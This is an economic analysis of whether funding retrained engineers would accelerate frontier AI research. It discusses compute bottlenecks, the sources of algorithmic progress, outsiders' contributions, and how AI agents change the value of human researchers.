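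Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the only attempt to estimate σ for frontier laboratories. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this they estimated a σ of 2.58, which suggests that compute and people are good substitutes.

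But the companies' models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of the latest model needed more compute each year. When Whitfill and Wu replace a company's total research compute with the number of these near-frontier experiments it could run, their estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, so researchers and near-frontier experiments look like strict complements.

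The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which final training runs used only 10% of research and development compute. That would mean research used nine times as much compute as the final runs. The two figures may define training differently, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about how AI companies use their chips.

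The exact value of σ matters little for a fund of this size. The table shows how much 10% more people would add to research effort if compute stayed fixed and people started with a one-third share.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 3.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.4% |
| 0 | 0% |

If σ is exactly 0, effort equals whichever input is scarcer. A field with 10,000 researchers and just enough compute to keep them busy gains nothing from the equivalent of 27 more, so the fund's 8-hour gain falls to zero. But even a σ of 0.01 would preserve about 90% of that gain, because 0.27% more people hardly changes the balance between people and chips. The compute bottleneck matters much more in debates about AI agents, which could multiply research labour hundreds of times.

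The people Forethought interviewed mostly named compute as the main limit, and one said that experiments were already waiting for chips. They also described ways to get more out of the same chips, such as stopping failed runs early and catching subtle bugs. Software engineers could help most with small experiments, which often take longer to code than to run. Writing good prompts and building the software around a finished model also need little compute. So the gain is unlikely to be zero, though laboratories short of chips would probably get less than the full 8 hours.

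A thought experiment about three imaginary companies tries to show that labour matters. Each company has about 10 million chip-years of computing:

- NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and engineers, 10 million chips and one year.
- SlowCorp has 800 people, 500 million chips and one week.
- AutomatedCorp has 200,000 people as good as the world's best, 200,000 chips and 50 years.

Most people expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp, even though both have the same total compute. The argument is that if losing so much labour would slow progress badly, gaining a lot should speed it up, so AutomatedCorp should be well ahead of both.

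One objection is that SlowCorp might do badly only because the change was sudden, leaving it with 625,000 chips per person and research methods designed for a few thousand. A company that had always worked this way would have automated more of its experiments. Another objection is that labour and compute may not have symmetrical effects. AutomatedCorp could run endless experiments on small models, but researchers probably couldn't have learned to build reasoning models by experimenting on something as weak as GPT-2. A possible reply is that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model and run most of its experiments near that size. The fund would change the ratio of people to chips by a fraction of 1%, so its prospects depend much more on how a normal company works than on either extreme.

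Recent experience suggests that labour still matters. Davidson argues that AI has already roughly doubled the speed of progress. If labour, from people and agents together, accounts for a third of research effort and compute stays fixed, that doubling would take roughly eight times as much labour. Anthropic's staff reported only a fourfold increase, which would make progress about 1.6 times as fast. If Davidson is right, labour's share is therefore probably above one third, unless other changes explain part of the speed-up.

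### Where past gains came from

The model assumes that research effort produces steady progress, which fits the history of language models poorly. In the revised version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The Transformer contributed 352x, and a better balance between model size and data contributed 3.7x. Together, these make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally. The many smaller changes they tested make up much of the rest.

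The gains from small improvements also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested on small models, the total gain was 7.9x, compared with the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate gains. A laboratory that finds six improvements of 1.2x may therefore get much less than the 3x predicted by multiplication. Extra researchers who mostly find small improvements would add less than the model implies.

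More importantly, Epoch AI's Anson Ho argues that existing models of AI progress could heavily overstate the importance of research effort, because they leave out how much of the gain came from scaling up the two large changes. In the extreme case, where research effort produced only the remaining 12% of the gains, the fund's 8 hours would fall to about one. That is too pessimistic, because researchers had to invent the Transformer before anyone could scale it up. Still, Ho's point means that much of the value of more researchers lies in a small chance that they find something similar. Better data might offer more regular gains, but Gundlach and colleagues didn't test datasets, so we can't estimate those gains from their results.

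### Whether people outside the laboratories can contribute

Many useful ideas have needed little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips, the number Hugging Face used for its standard tests. The original Transformer experiments ran on one machine with eight much older chips.

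A quarter of the 36 needed almost no training. They do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers only have to check that the answer is the same and the program runs faster. This is familiar work for a software engineer who has spent years speeding up code, though some of it requires many chips for a short time.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later tests on larger models, so they understate the compute needed to turn an idea into something a frontier laboratory would use. The hardware used to develop new improvements has also grown by about 2.1x a year. If this continues, a typical improvement in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, which the fund's grantees couldn't afford.

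Even an academic team with a supercomputer can run short of compute. According to Epoch AI, this kept Gundlach and colleagues from training models with more than 29 million parameters. Josephson points out that a leading laboratory's "small" experiment may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal improvements that don't show up on eight. An outsider could discard a very good idea because it made a small model slightly worse.

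Laboratories adopt ideas from outside. Of the 17 improvements that Barnett traced in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed only five. Some of the other 12 came from companies with far more compute than an independent researcher, so the count doesn't show how often laboratories take up work from people like the fund's grantees. A laboratory also has to test an outside idea at scale, using its own chips and staff time, before adopting it.

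A grantee who joins a laboratory avoids most of these problems. Suppose half of the middle estimate's 90 researchers work outside laboratories, where their research adds a quarter as much to frontier progress as it would inside. The group's contribution then falls from the equivalent of 27 established researchers to 17, and the yearly gain falls from 8 hours to 5.

### AI agents as substitutes or complements

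The 8-hour estimate assumes that AI agents' abilities stay the same, but agents are changing research faster than the fund could train anyone. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

If that continues, agents could replace the engineers before they had done much research. Chan and colleagues extrapolate a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete and tentatively conclude that by mid-2028 AI will be able to carry out research projects lasting several months. An engineer who started retraining in January 2027 would finish in July and have about a year to do research before mid-2028. Once agents match expert researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI's chips alone could run enough of them to do the work of 2 million to 200 million people,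 so adding the equivalent of 27 human researchers would make no noticeable difference.

Progress wouldn't speed up in proportion to those millions. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the work is difficult to divide up and that some experiments have to wait for the results of others. But both limits would reduce the value of extra people as well as extra agents.

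The case for training people depends on what agents still do badly. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of the debugging problems in OpenAI's tests that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. *Does AI speed up research?*, a newsletter article, describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which agents make the easier improvements and leave the harder ones for people. As of March 2026, agents could find improvements to frontier algorithms equivalent to about a week of professional work. Once agents have found all the easy improvements, people with research taste become more valuable because they can choose what to try next.

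Humans may not keep their advantage in research taste for long. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

Whether agents raise or lower the value of an extra person depends on which tasks that person can do. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones, identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds a similar model for AI research. Tadepalli disputes the assumption, made in most earlier models, that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong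 one. He argues that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

The table applies Tadepalli's equation to a field where agents supply ten times as much labour as people do. It uses Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In the table, a value of 1 means an extra person adds as much research as they would without agents. The last column recalculates the fund's middle estimate, with people and agents together making up a third of research effort.

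| Share of research tasks agents can do | Value of a person who can do the remaining tasks | Value of a person who can do only the agents' tasks | Fund's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 0.08 | 6 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 | 0.7 | 2 hours |
| 95% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 43 minutes |

When agents can do half the tasks, a person with good judgement adds 3.5 times as much research as before, because the agents do everything else. Someone who can only write and run routine code adds almost nothing. When agents can do nearly everything, people and agents become interchangeable, and researchers with good judgement are no more useful than those who can only do routine coding.

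The fund's gain falls in every row, even where each capable person has become more productive, because the rest of the field has gained even more from agents. The field would also improve algorithms more in an hour than it does today, so the fund could contribute more to algorithms while saving less time. The last column assumes that the grantees can do the remaining human tasks. If they can't, the gain will be smaller.
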